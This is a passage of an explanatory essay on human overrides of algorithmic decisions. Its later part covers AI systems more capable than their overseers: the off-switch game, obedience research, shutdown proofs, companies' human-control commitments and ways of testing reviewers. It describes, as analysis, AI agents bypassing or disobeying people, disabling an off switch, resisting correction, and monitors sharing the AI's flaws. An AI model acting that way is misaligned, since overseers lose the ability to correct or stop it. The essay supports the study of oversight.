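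Δ ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

V is the best total outcome she can expect from the decisions still to come. The right-hand side is how much one more override would add to that total, so she should use an override only when it gains at least as much now as she could expect to gain by saving it. This threshold falls when she has more overrides left.

In the simplest case, a caseworker has two decisions to make and can override only one recommendation. If she saves the override for the second decision, she can expect the average gain from using it, so she should override the first recommendation only when she would gain more than that average. Suppose that in one office, an override gains 10 units in half of cases and nothing in the rest. In another, it gains 2 units in 45 percent of cases, 82 units in 5 percent and nothing in the rest. The average gain is 5 units in both offices. A caseworker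 in the first office should override the first recommendation half of the time, whenever she would gain anything. In the second office, she should pass up gains of 2 units and override the first recommendation only 5 percent of the time.

Multiplying every gain by 100 would also multiply the threshold by 100, so she would override equally often. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a broad class of cases, with any number of decisions and overrides. How often someone should override depends on whether the gains are similar or a few are much larger than the rest, not on their overall size. In a simulation with five overrides and 20 decisions, people facing rare, very large gains saved most of their overrides until near the end, while those facing similar gains used them at a nearly constant rate. Two offices with the same resources could therefore have quite different override patterns and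 both be right.

In the model, the caseworker knows what each override would gain and never makes a harmful one. Most of the evidence on overrides concerns people who get this wrong, so the model can help someone with good judgment ration overrides, but it is little help in determining whether their judgment is good. The St. Louis records also support the model only weakly. The caseworkers had no fixed number of overrides, and Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that staffing and intake schedules could explain why departures from the usual rule peaked on Mondays.

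A fixed cap has practical drawbacks too. Near the end of the period, staff have a reason to use their remaining overrides on weaker cases, because saved overrides are losing their value. And if a data fault made hundreds of recommendations wrong in March, staff could run out of overrides by April. A safer rule lets staff keep overriding past the limit but has someone investigate why there are so many overrides.

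### Judging first, and earning the right

Green and the EDPS both think that having people judge a case before they see the model's answer can help, though it did not make the doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial more accurate. It also takes time, which rules it out for urgent decisions. It is mainly useful for measurement, and collecting a first judgment in a random tenth of cases would provide most of the information with a tenth of the extra work.

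Most workplaces that let only people with a good record override would find it as hard to separate skill from luck as it was with the bail judges. If 40 officers with no skill each made 100 overrides, each with an even chance of being right, two or three of them would still be right at least 58 times, and a service that let only its top scorers override would be rewarding their luck.

Making permission to override depend on the track record of a type of reason is more practical than using each officer's own record. A probation service could pool all officers' overrides based on a call to the family, and collect several hundred much sooner than any one officer could.

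### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many of those used for hiring, lending and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation, and halt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Policing, migration and border control are exempt from this rule where the law considers it disproportionate.

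These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts them on December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

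Capping the number of overrides, or allowing them only for a fixed list of reasons, might conflict with the power to disregard the output in any situation, though the article requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate". A rule is probably easier to defend if it restricts when people can replace the output but doesn't limit when they can stop it.

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, bans obstructing or disabling the human mechanisms that control AI, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*. The article suggests that letting staff's judgment weaken through over-reliance on AI might itself break that law, but this is one writer's reading. Article 14, for its part, requires that people be able to override a system but sets no test of whether overrides improve decisions.

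### The case against oversight duties

Green thinks that duties like these can do harm. Green's 2022 journal article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. The policies depend on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people cannot do. They also make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because someone is supposed to catch the mistakes. An agency can then adopt a tool it should have rejected, and both the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility when the tool does harm.

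Green would move the burden from the overseer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could adopt it.

The EDPS paper, which does not represent the EDPS's official position, questions many of the same assumptions. One is that staff will want to catch errors. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt system compared tax and welfare records and sent people debt notices. Employees were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because management had set volume targets. Another assumption is that explanations help. In an experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong recommendations with easily understood explanations led them to choose worse antidepressant treatments. The paper concludes that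 human oversight cannot make up for a defective system.

Green's first claim is too strong if it means that people never catch errors, since the hotline workers in Allegheny County resisted many of the wrong scores. But his remedy doesn't depend on that claim. If some forms of oversight work and others fail, an agency has even more reason to test its own before relying on it.

Defenders reply that accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists others, such as justifying a decision, respecting the dignity of the person it affects, taking responsibility for it and slowing the process down. Someone who loses a benefit may want to put her case to an official who can answer for the decision, even if that official predicts no better than the model. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analyzed policy submissions, also treats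 human review as a way to uphold dignity. But it notes that organizations designed their existing appeal processes to catch human errors, and that few of the submissions considered whether those processes would suit algorithms. *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (Goldenfein, 2026) adds that it is hard to show that oversight achieves such aims.

The defenders' reply works better for appeals than for routine approval. A person who appeals can give the reviewer information the model didn't have, for example that a debt belongs to someone else with the same name. Such private information is the best reason to override, and the person also gets a hearing. An employee who approves hundreds of recommendations a day has no such information and doesn't hear from the people affected. If she takes the blame for errors she had no way of seeing, she protects the system as what the anthropologist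 Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Crootof and colleagues accept much of this criticism and want lawmakers to regulate the people and the machine as one system, instead of carelessly adding a person to it.

### Keeping records and scoring overrides

An audit starts with a record of every decision, including those where the person accepted the recommendation. The record should contain the model's output, the person's first judgment if there was one, the final decision, the reason for it and what happened afterward.

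The auditor then scores the overrides separately from the other decisions. For example, two offices each made 1,000 decisions between two options and overrode the model 100 times.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted recommendations that were right | 810 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| Overrides that were right | 58 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| All decisions that were right | 86.8% | 84.0% |
| What the model alone would have achieved | 85.2% | 88.0% |

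The offices' overall accuracy is similar, but overrides added 16 correct decisions in office A and lost 40 in office B.

Office A's manager should not celebrate yet, because 58 out of 100 could be luck. A 95 percent confidence interval for a share s of n overrides is roughly

s ± 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / n)

If 58 of 100 overrides were correct, the 95 percent interval is 0.58 ± 0.097, or about 48 to 68 percent. This includes 50 percent, so the overrides may be no better than a coin toss. If 58 percent of 400 overrides were correct, the interval would be about 53 to 63 percent, and the manager could be fairly confident that they helped. If the true figure is 58 percent, an office needs about 300 overrides for an 80 percent chance that the interval excludes 50 percent.

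The auditor should set the target before looking at the results, because 50 percent is right only when there are two options and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. The formula applies only to independent cases, so 100 overrides prompted by one broken data feed provide little more evidence than one.

### Planting errors and drawing lots

Scoring overrides doesn't measure the errors that staff let through. Both offices accepted 90 wrong recommendations, and where outcomes take years or the decision prevents anyone from observing them, nobody may ever discover such errors. Airport security gets around this problem with software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS suggests using similar methods for people who oversee automated decisions.

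An auditor can measure how often staff catch the model's errors by replacing a few correct recommendations with wrong ones and withdrawing them before anyone acts on them. If staff catch 48 of 80, the catch rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 49 to 71 percent. The auditor also has to count how often staff override correct recommendations, since someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Planted errors should resemble the model's real ones and be rare. People are less vigilant when errors are rare, so a test with many of them would make staff look more alert than they usually are.

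Where it is ethical, an organization can also use a lottery to decide which override requests take effect. Suppose officers ask to move 1,400 people from low to high risk, and a lottery grants half of the requests. Of the 700 people who stay at low, 10 percent are arrested, compared with 4 percent of other low-scoring people, so the officers had noticed a real danger. Of the 700 who move to high, 6 percent are arrested, so closer supervision prevented some arrests. Without the lottery, the danger the officers noticed and the effect of supervision would be mixed together, as they are in the federal probation data. The test needs many people, since even 700 in each group give only about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 10 and 6 percent.

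In bail decisions, a lottery would also show how some defendants behave when released even though a judge wanted to detain them. But few courts could justify using a lottery to release someone a judge considers dangerous. Lotteries are suitable when both options are lawful and reasonable people disagree about which is better, but not when someone has reported a specific, serious threat.

### Signs that a rule is failing

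A very low override rate is hard to interpret. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. The EDPS treats this as a reason to question how independent their judgment was. But the World Economic Forum article describes a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI only about 2 percent of the time and were right in nearly nine out of ten of those cases. The article doesn't explain how the researchers established who was right. A rate near zero is still a reason to plant errors in the AI's recommendations, because only that test can show whether staff are paying attention.

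| Sign | Possible causes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all overrides go in one direction | Staff fear blame for one kind of mistake, or the model's cut-off is wrong | Check calibration, correct the cut-off for everyone, and require equally good evidence in both directions |
| The reasons are already in the model | Staff count facts twice, or the model gives them too little weight | Show staff the inputs, and refit the model to test the weights |
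| The override rate is near zero | The model is very good, or staff lack time, information or authority | Plant errors; if staff miss them, cut caseloads or replace routine approval with careful review of a sample |
| The same new fact keeps coming up | The model lacks a useful input | Add the fact and test whether predictions improve |
| Overrides suddenly increase | A data fault, a new type of case or a change in capacity | Check the data and capacity before blaming the staff or the model |
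| Overrides cluster just below a cut-off | Vague impressions are deciding close cases | Require a fact that a second person can confirm |

### A sample rule for a probation service

This rule is for a service whose tool assigns each person one of four risk levels. The numbers are starting points, and the lottery would need legal and ethical approval.

1. The tool sets the risk level, which is a prediction of rearrest within 24 months and nothing else.
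2. Any officer who has read the file and met the person may stop a change of level for up to ten working days by naming the fact that causes concern. The person stays at the current level while a second officer checks the fact. There is no limit on stops.
3. An officer may ask to replace the level only because of a fact that the tool does not count, that a second officer can confirm, and that there is good reason to think changes the risk. The request form lists everything the tool counts. A person's manner in an interview does not qualify.
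4. The same standard applies to raising and lowering a level.
5. Officers record extra work, such as location monitoring, separately and leave the risk level alone.
6. The officer states the fact, its source and its expected effect in no more than three sentences. A second officer sees the file and the fact, but not the level requested, and chooses a level. If the two officers disagree, the tool's level stands.
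7. For the first two years, a lottery grants half of the requests that both officers support and refuses the rest. Cases with a specific threat to someone's safety do not enter the lottery, and the officers' level takes effect at once.
8. In one case in ten, chosen at random, the officer records a level before seeing the tool's.
9. Each quarter, the auditor shows officers a wrong level on 20 files and corrects it before anyone acts on it.
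10. If an office asks to replace more than 5 percent of levels in a quarter, the auditor examines the tool's data and the office's reasons. Officers may continue to make requests in the meantime.
11. Each year, the auditor publishes the results by direction and type of reason. If a reason keeps coming up, the service tests it as an input to the tool.
12. The right to replace a level ends after five years unless the results show that replacements improve the predictions. The right to stop a change continues.

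## Overriding AI that is more capable than its overseers

A probation service can check its override rule because the tool makes one kind of prediction from a known list of facts, and the service can count arrests two years later. Overseers have much less evidence for judging when to override AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of their own actions. In one afternoon an agent might rewrite a payroll program, answer a supplier and draft a safety report. Some of its mistakes will show up months later, people will disagree about whether others were mistakes, and nobody will notice the rest. The agent may also be better at the work than the person who can overrule it.

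### What carries over from risk scores

The same arithmetic of disagreement applies here, and as the AI improves, the person becomes less likely to be right when the two disagree. Suppose a person chooses correctly between two options 80 percent of the time, and the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's.

| AI's accuracy | How often the person is right when they disagree |
|---|---|
| 80% | 50% |
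| 95% | 17% |
| 99% | 4% |

The experiments on people working with AI point the same way, since the combination lost most where the AI was stronger.

An organization may also have little time to find out how its staff compare with an AI model. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews cases in which AI overtook human experts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts scored 65 percent in late 2023 and the best model scored 39 percent. Within about a year, leading models had passed the experts. A two-year lottery like the one in the sample probation rule could therefore produce good evidence about a model that is no longer in use.

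Broken-leg cases should become rarer too. Staff had to override the older formulas in these cases because they had no way to enter an unexpected fact. With a language model, the person can often state the fact and ask for a new answer. If the two still disagree, the person can no longer justify an override by knowing something the AI doesn't. The AI may still have misapplied the fact, as the models did with the invented law on spacecraft crews, but the person now needs a reason to think so.

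The evidence that models outperform experts is harder to apply to open-ended work. Meehl and his successors compared predictions with outcomes that both sides accepted, such as grades or arrests. Nobody can do that for a safety report whose flaws may never be discovered. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, the case for dropping overrides is strongest on tasks where an organization can test whether the AI does better, and much weaker on the rest.

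People may be least able to catch an AI's errors when it is more capable than they are. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), catching errors depends on whether anyone can detect them, whether the overseer in particular can, and whether the available interventions work. All three are in doubt when the AI is more capable than its overseer.

### Reasons that accuracy leaves out

The table treats each disagreement as a separate question with an agreed answer, but copies of the same AI share errors. If 100 clerks each handle 100 insurance claims a day and one of them misreads a new rule, at most 100 claims go wrong. If copies of one model handle all 10,000 claims and the model misreads the rule, every claim under that rule goes wrong. Someone who notices can prevent all of these errors by stopping the model once. A mistaken stop would delay all 10,000 claims, so it is better to be able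 to hold only the claims under the new rule.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models were not capable enough of secretly pursuing their own aims to cause severe harm. DeepMind assumed that oversight of AI inside the company would work at least as well as oversight of employees, but the reviewers object that it did not demonstrate this. AI can produce more than people can realistically review, and people tend to check less as they come to trust it. The paper also raises the concern that if AI helps write the monitoring software, the same flaw could affect both the work and the checks on it.

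An AI can also predict accurately while pursuing the wrong aim. Suppose a hospital tells an agent to shorten the waiting list, and the agent removes patients who miss one phone call. It may be excellent at predicting who will miss a call. A manager who objects is disputing the agent's aim, so her own record at prediction is no reason to ignore her.

Fairness, dignity and accountability are also reasons to give people authority over an AI, but they are stronger reasons for a right of appeal than for having a person routinely approve everything the AI does.

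### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, computer scientists Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an AI that aims to benefit a person would let that person switch it off. The AI is considering an action but is unsure whether it would benefit the person. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the AI off.

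Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the person, and switching off is worth 0.

- If the AI acts at once, the average result is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1.
- If it defers to a person who never errs, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, so the average is 0.5 × 10 = 5.
- If the person errs with probability e, she allows the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e. The average is 0.5 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.5 × (−8) × e, or 5 − 9e.

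If e is the person's error rate, deferring is better than acting when 5 − 9e is greater than 1, so the AI should leave the switch alone as long as she is wrong less than 4/9 of the time, or about 44 percent. Even with that many errors, her decision is evidence about whether the action is good. If the switch went off at random, the AI would learn nothing from it and would have no reason to risk being switched off.

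The result changes if the AI has good grounds for confidence. Let p be the probability that the action is good. Acting is then worth 18p − 8 on average, and deferring is worth 10p − 2pe − 8e. Deferring is better only if

e < 8(1 − p) / (8 + 2p)

| Chance that the action is good | Average value of acting | Deferring is better if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 44% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 8% |
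| 99% | 9.8 | 0.8% |

This is the earlier argument for fewer overrides, except that here the AI itself could do the calculation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has accurate information about what it is supposed to do and the toddler has little idea, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

The danger is that the AI may be overconfident. If it puts the chance that acting will turn out well at 99 percent when the real chance is 50 percent, and the person errs 10 percent of the time, it will act and get 1 on average, when deferring would have given 4.1. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models mostly stated a confidence of 80 to 100 percent whether or not they were right. Newer models may be better calibrated, but an off switch that works only when the AI is well calibrated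 gives little protection against overconfidence.

Rare disasters also strengthen the case for an AI deferring to a person. Suppose an action is worth +10 in 99 cases out of 100 and −800 in the remaining case, and blocking it is worth 0. Acting is worth 1.9 on average. Deferring to a person who errs with probability e is worth 9.9 − 17.9e, which is better as long as e is below about 45 percent. An AI that is right 99 percent of the time may therefore need an overseer who is far less reliable, if its remaining mistakes are bad enough.

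But this assumes that the person is as good at spotting disasters as at recognizing good actions. If she misses every disaster and blocks one good action in ten, deferring to her only makes things worse. The original paper's model of human error is optimistic because it assumes people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. An AI's most harmful mistakes could also be the hardest to see. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) instead works out what the AI will do for any pattern of human error and any belief the AI has about the action.

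Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that in their game the AI can learn what the person wants only from the switch. An AI with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds Ryan Carey's result that an AI with wrong assumptions about people's values or rationality may resist correction even though its designers built it to defer. Designers can't solve this by making the AI as uncertain as possible, since it would then fail to pick out actions worth proposing.

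### What obedience costs and when it protects

In the off-switch game, the person can only allow an action or block it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) lets the person give orders, which is closer to a right to replace the AI's decision. It compares an AI that always obeys with one that treats each order as evidence of what the person wants. The second AI estimates how much weight she gives to each feature of the options and picks the best option by that estimate.

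Milli and colleagues define an AI's autonomy advantage as the average value of what it does minus the average value of what the person ordered. An AI that always obeys has an advantage of zero. An AI that makes the best use of the person's orders to infer and serve her preferences does better on average, if its model of her is right and she sometimes orders things that don't serve those preferences. It eventually obeys only the orders that are best for her.

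Like Goldberg's models of clinicians, the AI gains by removing inconsistency. It also shares their weakness, because a model of a person's judgments leaves out anything she considered that the model has no term for.

For example, an AI that plans deliveries might have data only on the time and cost of each route. Route A is the fastest and cheapest, route B is slower and more expensive, and route C is the worst on both. The owner orders B because A passes a school at the end of the school day. No weighting of time and cost makes B the best route, so the AI treats her order as a mistake and uses A instead.

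In simulations by Milli and colleagues, an AI whose model of people's preferences left out some features they cared about disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than an AI that always obeyed. An AI whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Designers who are unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

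An AI can also look for signs that its model is incomplete. In one version, it obeys the first ten orders and checks whether each one, taken alone, fits its model. If the orders often don't fit, the AI keeps obeying. This improved results when the model was missing features and did no harm otherwise. Milli and colleagues conclude that AI should eventually decide for itself when to follow an order, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

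The simulated people always know what they want and make only random mistakes. A real overseer may have been misled, possibly by the AI itself, and her orders will then be consistently wrong. The simulations support an AI's obedience as protection against its having a poor model of human values, but they can't show how well that protection works in a hospital or a company.

### When the AI knows things the person does not

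The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the AI knows, which is least plausible for the most capable systems. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In the paper's example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, but not which kind of code the AI is about to run. The AI knows the kind of code but not the version. All four combinations of version and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

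| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2, for an overall average of 1. That average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code. The best policy has the AI bypass the person half of the time, even though she makes no mistakes and the AI has the same goal.

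In this case, if the AI could tell her which code it has, she could make every decision herself and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues show that whenever one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely decide alone. But giving the person only a little more information sometimes makes it optimal for the AI to defer less. An organization that improves its reviewers' dashboards should therefore not assume that the AI now has more reason to wait for them.

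All of this depends on the person and the AI having the same aims. If she can't be sure that they do, she also can't tell whether the AI bypassed her for her own good.

*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) shows that an AI whose preferences differ from a person's can sometimes help that person choose better. In the paper's example, Alice is choosing between three routes. Alone, she picks the best one 90 percent of the time and mistakes the second-best for it the other 10 percent. A map service that shared her preferences would offer her those two routes, and she would still choose wrongly 10 percent of the time. A service with different preferences might offer her the best and the worst, and she would always choose the best.

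This works only because the best route is on the list. If the service left it out, Alice's right to choose wouldn't help unless she could also reject the whole list. The result is a reason to value advisers who make different mistakes from one's own, but it doesn't justify giving the final decision to an AI with different aims.

### Stopping and replacing come apart

Suppose an AI agent proposes to move a company's payroll to a new database tonight. The manager could not write better code for the move, so she would be foolish to replace the agent's code with her own. But she knows that payday is tomorrow, and she can hold the job until someone has tested the backups. She needs only enough doubt to justify the delay, and the amount she needs does not rise just because the agent is a better programmer than she is.

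A growing gap in ability is therefore a much stronger argument against replacements than against stops. It does make stops less useful, because the manager may no longer be able to tell which actions are doubtful.

However, stopping an AI partway through a task can also do harm. If the manager halts the move halfway, half of the staff may have records in one database and half in the other. A surgical robot that freezes while it is holding an artery closed could kill the patient. In the earlier example, an error did 50 units of harm and stopping did 1, so a 2 percent chance of error was enough to justify stopping. If stopping midway does 30 units of harm, the chance of error has to be at least 60 percent. In an emergency, even a short delay can do harm, for example when an AI is cutting demand to prevent a regional power failure.

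*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes a proof by Carey and Tom Everitt that people benefit on average, or at least lose nothing, if three conditions hold: the AI shuts down when told to, the person gives the order whenever shutting down would be better, and an immediate shutdown would not itself be harmful on average. AI developers can work on the first condition. The second depends on overseers judging correctly, which much of the record in courts and hospitals gives reason to doubt, and the third fails in the middle of an operation. The paper also shows that an AI can accept correction without benefiting people, or the reverse.

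*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) responds by defining the requirement for particular circumstances, since the desirable shutdown behavior may vary between them. It also lets an AI encourage people to shut it down if its actions would lead to catastrophe. In practice, someone has to decide in advance what "stop" means at each stage of a job. Before the payroll move starts, it can mean doing nothing. Halfway through, it should mean going back to the old database or finishing the current batch, whichever the company has tested.

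*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that act faster than people can follow and do things nobody can reverse. People therefore have to be able to stop irreversible actions before they happen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends requiring a human decision at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Developers can relax the approvals as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible for frequent actions, but a long record of sending harmless emails is weak evidence of how an agent would handle its first irreversible transfer.

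### What AI companies say about human control

A right to stop an AI is of little use if the AI can get around it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that a superintelligent AI would have to value accepting limits it could overcome, unless its design made evasion impossible however capable it was. Nobody has shown how to build such a design. The paper also considers whether an AI might reason its way to accepting the limits because they help it keep people's trust. The published positions of several leading companies rely heavily on training models to accept human control.

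OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on October 29, 2026. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* that the revision adds a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, so the change may be smaller than it sounds.

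Microsoft published a 37-page draft code for its own models in September (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and was asking for comments. It planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

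On November 25, 2026, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Anthropic responded that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both argued publicly for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

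Responding to an Axios report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was "absurd" to suggest he favored surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

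Amodei's distinction is useful whatever one's view of the dispute. A passenger who drives worse than the car should probably not take the wheel, but she still chooses the destination and can ask the car to pull over. The evidence against overrides is mostly about interventions like taking the wheel, and it gives no reason to let an AI choose the goal. The distinction is harder to apply to an agent that runs a hospital's waiting list, because its choices about how to do the job also determine who gets treated first.

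These commitments also cover only part of what a working override requires, because even a model that always obeys a command to stop is no safer if nobody notices when to give one.

### How to test the overseers

Approval rates can't show whether people are overseeing an AI well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that if developers train AI on the approval of tired or inattentive reviewers, they may reward it for work that makes oversight less effective. The paper recommends auditing approvals against independent measures of oversight quality.

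An auditor can test reviewers by planting errors, such as a security flaw in an agent's otherwise sound program. Errors that people invent are likely to be ones that people can spot, so the results will exaggerate how many of the AI's own mistakes reviewers would catch. The auditor should therefore also test reviewers on real AI mistakes that people discovered later.

Testers can measure how well people replace an AI's answers, as well as how well they decide when to stop them, by using tasks whose answers only the testers know. They could choose engineering problems that specialists have already solved, and give the AI's answers to reviewers who are less expert than the AI. The reviewers may accept an answer, stop it or substitute their own, and the testers can still mark the results. This method can't reproduce a problem that no specialist can solve, so the results become less informative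 as the AI's ability moves further beyond that of specialists.

Comparing reviewers with and without help from another AI shows whether that help can let them keep up with a more capable agent. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks and makes a serious error in 50 of them. Each error does 50 units of harm unless a reviewer flags it. Stopping any task adds 1 unit of harm, and replacing a good result with the reviewer's own work adds 10. Assume, in the reviewers' favor, that either stopping the task or replacing the result fully corrects a real error.

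| | Unaided reviewers | Reviewers with a second AI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged, of 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Good results flagged, of 950 | 95 | 38 |
| Net benefit if they stop what they flag | 640 | 1,677 |
| Net benefit if they replace what they flag | −200 | 1,370 |

The unaided reviewers should be allowed to stop the agent but not to replace its work, although they would flag the same tasks either way. The aided reviewers could be allowed to do both, but they would still do more good by stopping the agent than by replacing its work. A real test should also include errors that the second AI is likely to miss. If it comes from the same developer as the agent, or from the same model, it may make the same mistakes and wrongly reassure the reviewer.

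Published results from 2025 and 2026 only partly address when people should override an AI more capable than they are. In a trial of 44 physicians, researchers planted errors in an AI's advice, and Everett and colleagues compared doctors with and without AI. Both trials used written cases with known answers and models well behind today's best. Neither trial had people supervise an agent through a long task or compared stopping an AI with replacing its decision.

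Reviewers may also lose the skills that make them useful. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. After their clinics began using AI routinely, the doctors found such growths in 22.4 percent of examinations done without AI, down from 28.4 percent before. The patients before and after were not fully comparable, so the doctors may not have got worse. But an organization that relies on people to catch an AI's mistakes should test them without AI from time to time, and repeat all of these tests when it changes the model.
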